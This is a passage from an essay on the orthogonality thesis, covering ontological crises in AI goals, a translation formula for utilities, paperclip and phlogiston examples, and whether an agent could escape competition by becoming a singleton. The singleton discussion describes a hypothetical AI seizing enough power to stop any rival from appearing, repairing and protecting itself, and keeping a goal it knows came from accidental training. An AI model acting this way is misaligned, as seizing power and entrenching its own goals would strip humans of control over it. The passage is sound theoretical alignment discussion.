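The most developed argument about why a goal may be hard to keep is that intelligence changes the concepts an agent uses to state it. *No Strong Orthogonality* takes this argument partly from the critic Jessica Taylor. She holds that people's values depend on their picture of what exists, so some of those values change when the picture does. Intelligence and goals would then be correlated, even if greater intelligence didn't lead every agent to the same goal.

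De Blanc (2011) named the problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. An agent's ontology is its model of what the world contains. If the agent replaces its ontology, its original goal may no longer be well defined, and it has to resolve this crisis before it can plan. De Blanc argued that agents need a well-defined procedure for doing so.

One natural procedure is to translate. Let $U(x)$ be the score of a state $x$ in the old model, and let $T(x \mid y)$ be the degree to which a state $y$ in the new model corresponds to $x$. The agent can then score new states with

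$$U'(y) = \sum_x T(x \mid y)\, U(x).$$

Choosing $T$ is difficult where the old concept was vague, as it was for the simulated paperclip. A commenter on Arbital wondered what a paperclip maximiser would do on learning that static electricity can also hold papers together. Suppose the agent can make either 1,000 wire clips or 1,500 static ones. It should make the static ones if each counts as a full paperclip, but the wire ones if a static clip counts as half, since 1,500 static clips would then be worth only 750 paperclips. Both translations fit every clip the agent had seen before.

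Someone whom the aliens paid for paperclips could ask them which clips they would pay for, while an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake may have nobody to ask. But that agent can settle on one translation and keep to it, without needing to find a hidden right answer. After that, the question takes no more thought than it would for the paid person. It could still take a lot of thought if new discoveries kept reopening it, or if the agent deliberated at length over each one.

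Some goals have no equivalent in a more accurate picture of the world. The same commenter asked about an agent that wants to maximise phlogiston, a substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. If the agent learned modern chemistry, it would discover that phlogiston doesn't exist. It might then pursue something that plays a similar role, or it might have nothing left to pursue. Goals that rest on a factual mistake, including some human goals such as pleasing a river spirit, are therefore hard to combine with high intelligence. The goal of making paperclips doesn't have this problem, because bent wire will still exist whatever physicists discover about the particles in it.

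Taylor's argument makes it likely that an agent's goals will shift somewhat as it learns. Critics who share her view add that nobody has found a satisfactory way to translate an old goal into a new ontology. But an agent whose idea of a paperclip has become slightly broader can compete as well as it did before. Showing that it would fall behind would require measuring how much computation it spends on translating its goal, and neither the critics nor the defenders of the thesis have proposed a way to do that.

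### An agent without rivals

Competition has to last long enough to remove a goal. *No Strong Orthogonality* recognises this as the strongest objection to its argument. An agent with an odd goal might need to win only once if it then became a singleton, an agent powerful enough to stop any rival from appearing. Having the goal of making paperclips, for example, might make the agent 5 per cent less efficient, but with no competitors left, it would only make about 5 per cent fewer paperclips.

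The essay replies that a singleton can't stop thinking, because it has to repair itself, watch for new threats and prevent its descendants from turning against it. That is probably true, but a paperclip maximiser has good reason to do all of this to protect its paperclips. The essay also argues that it is contradictory for an agent to be reflective enough to conquer everything and never notice that its goal was an accident of training. But the agent could notice this and keep the goal, just as many people know that evolution gave them their love for their children and still love them.

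Christiano's first example is a more serious problem for a singleton, because the competition it describes takes place inside the agent. Defeating every outside rival would not stop internal processes from spreading at the expense of the goal. A singleton could spend half its resources on controlling these processes, which no agent in a close race could do without losing, but it would still fail if no amount of effort were enough.

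Several agents could also agree to limit competition. Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require this, at least to prevent anyone from creating locusts, and he finds the prospect frightening. Whoever enforced the limits would need great foresight and control, and might use that control to set up a tyranny or to stop all further growth and discovery. He also isn't sure such limits are possible, since selection happens at many levels at once and agents may gradually come to value their means for their own sake.
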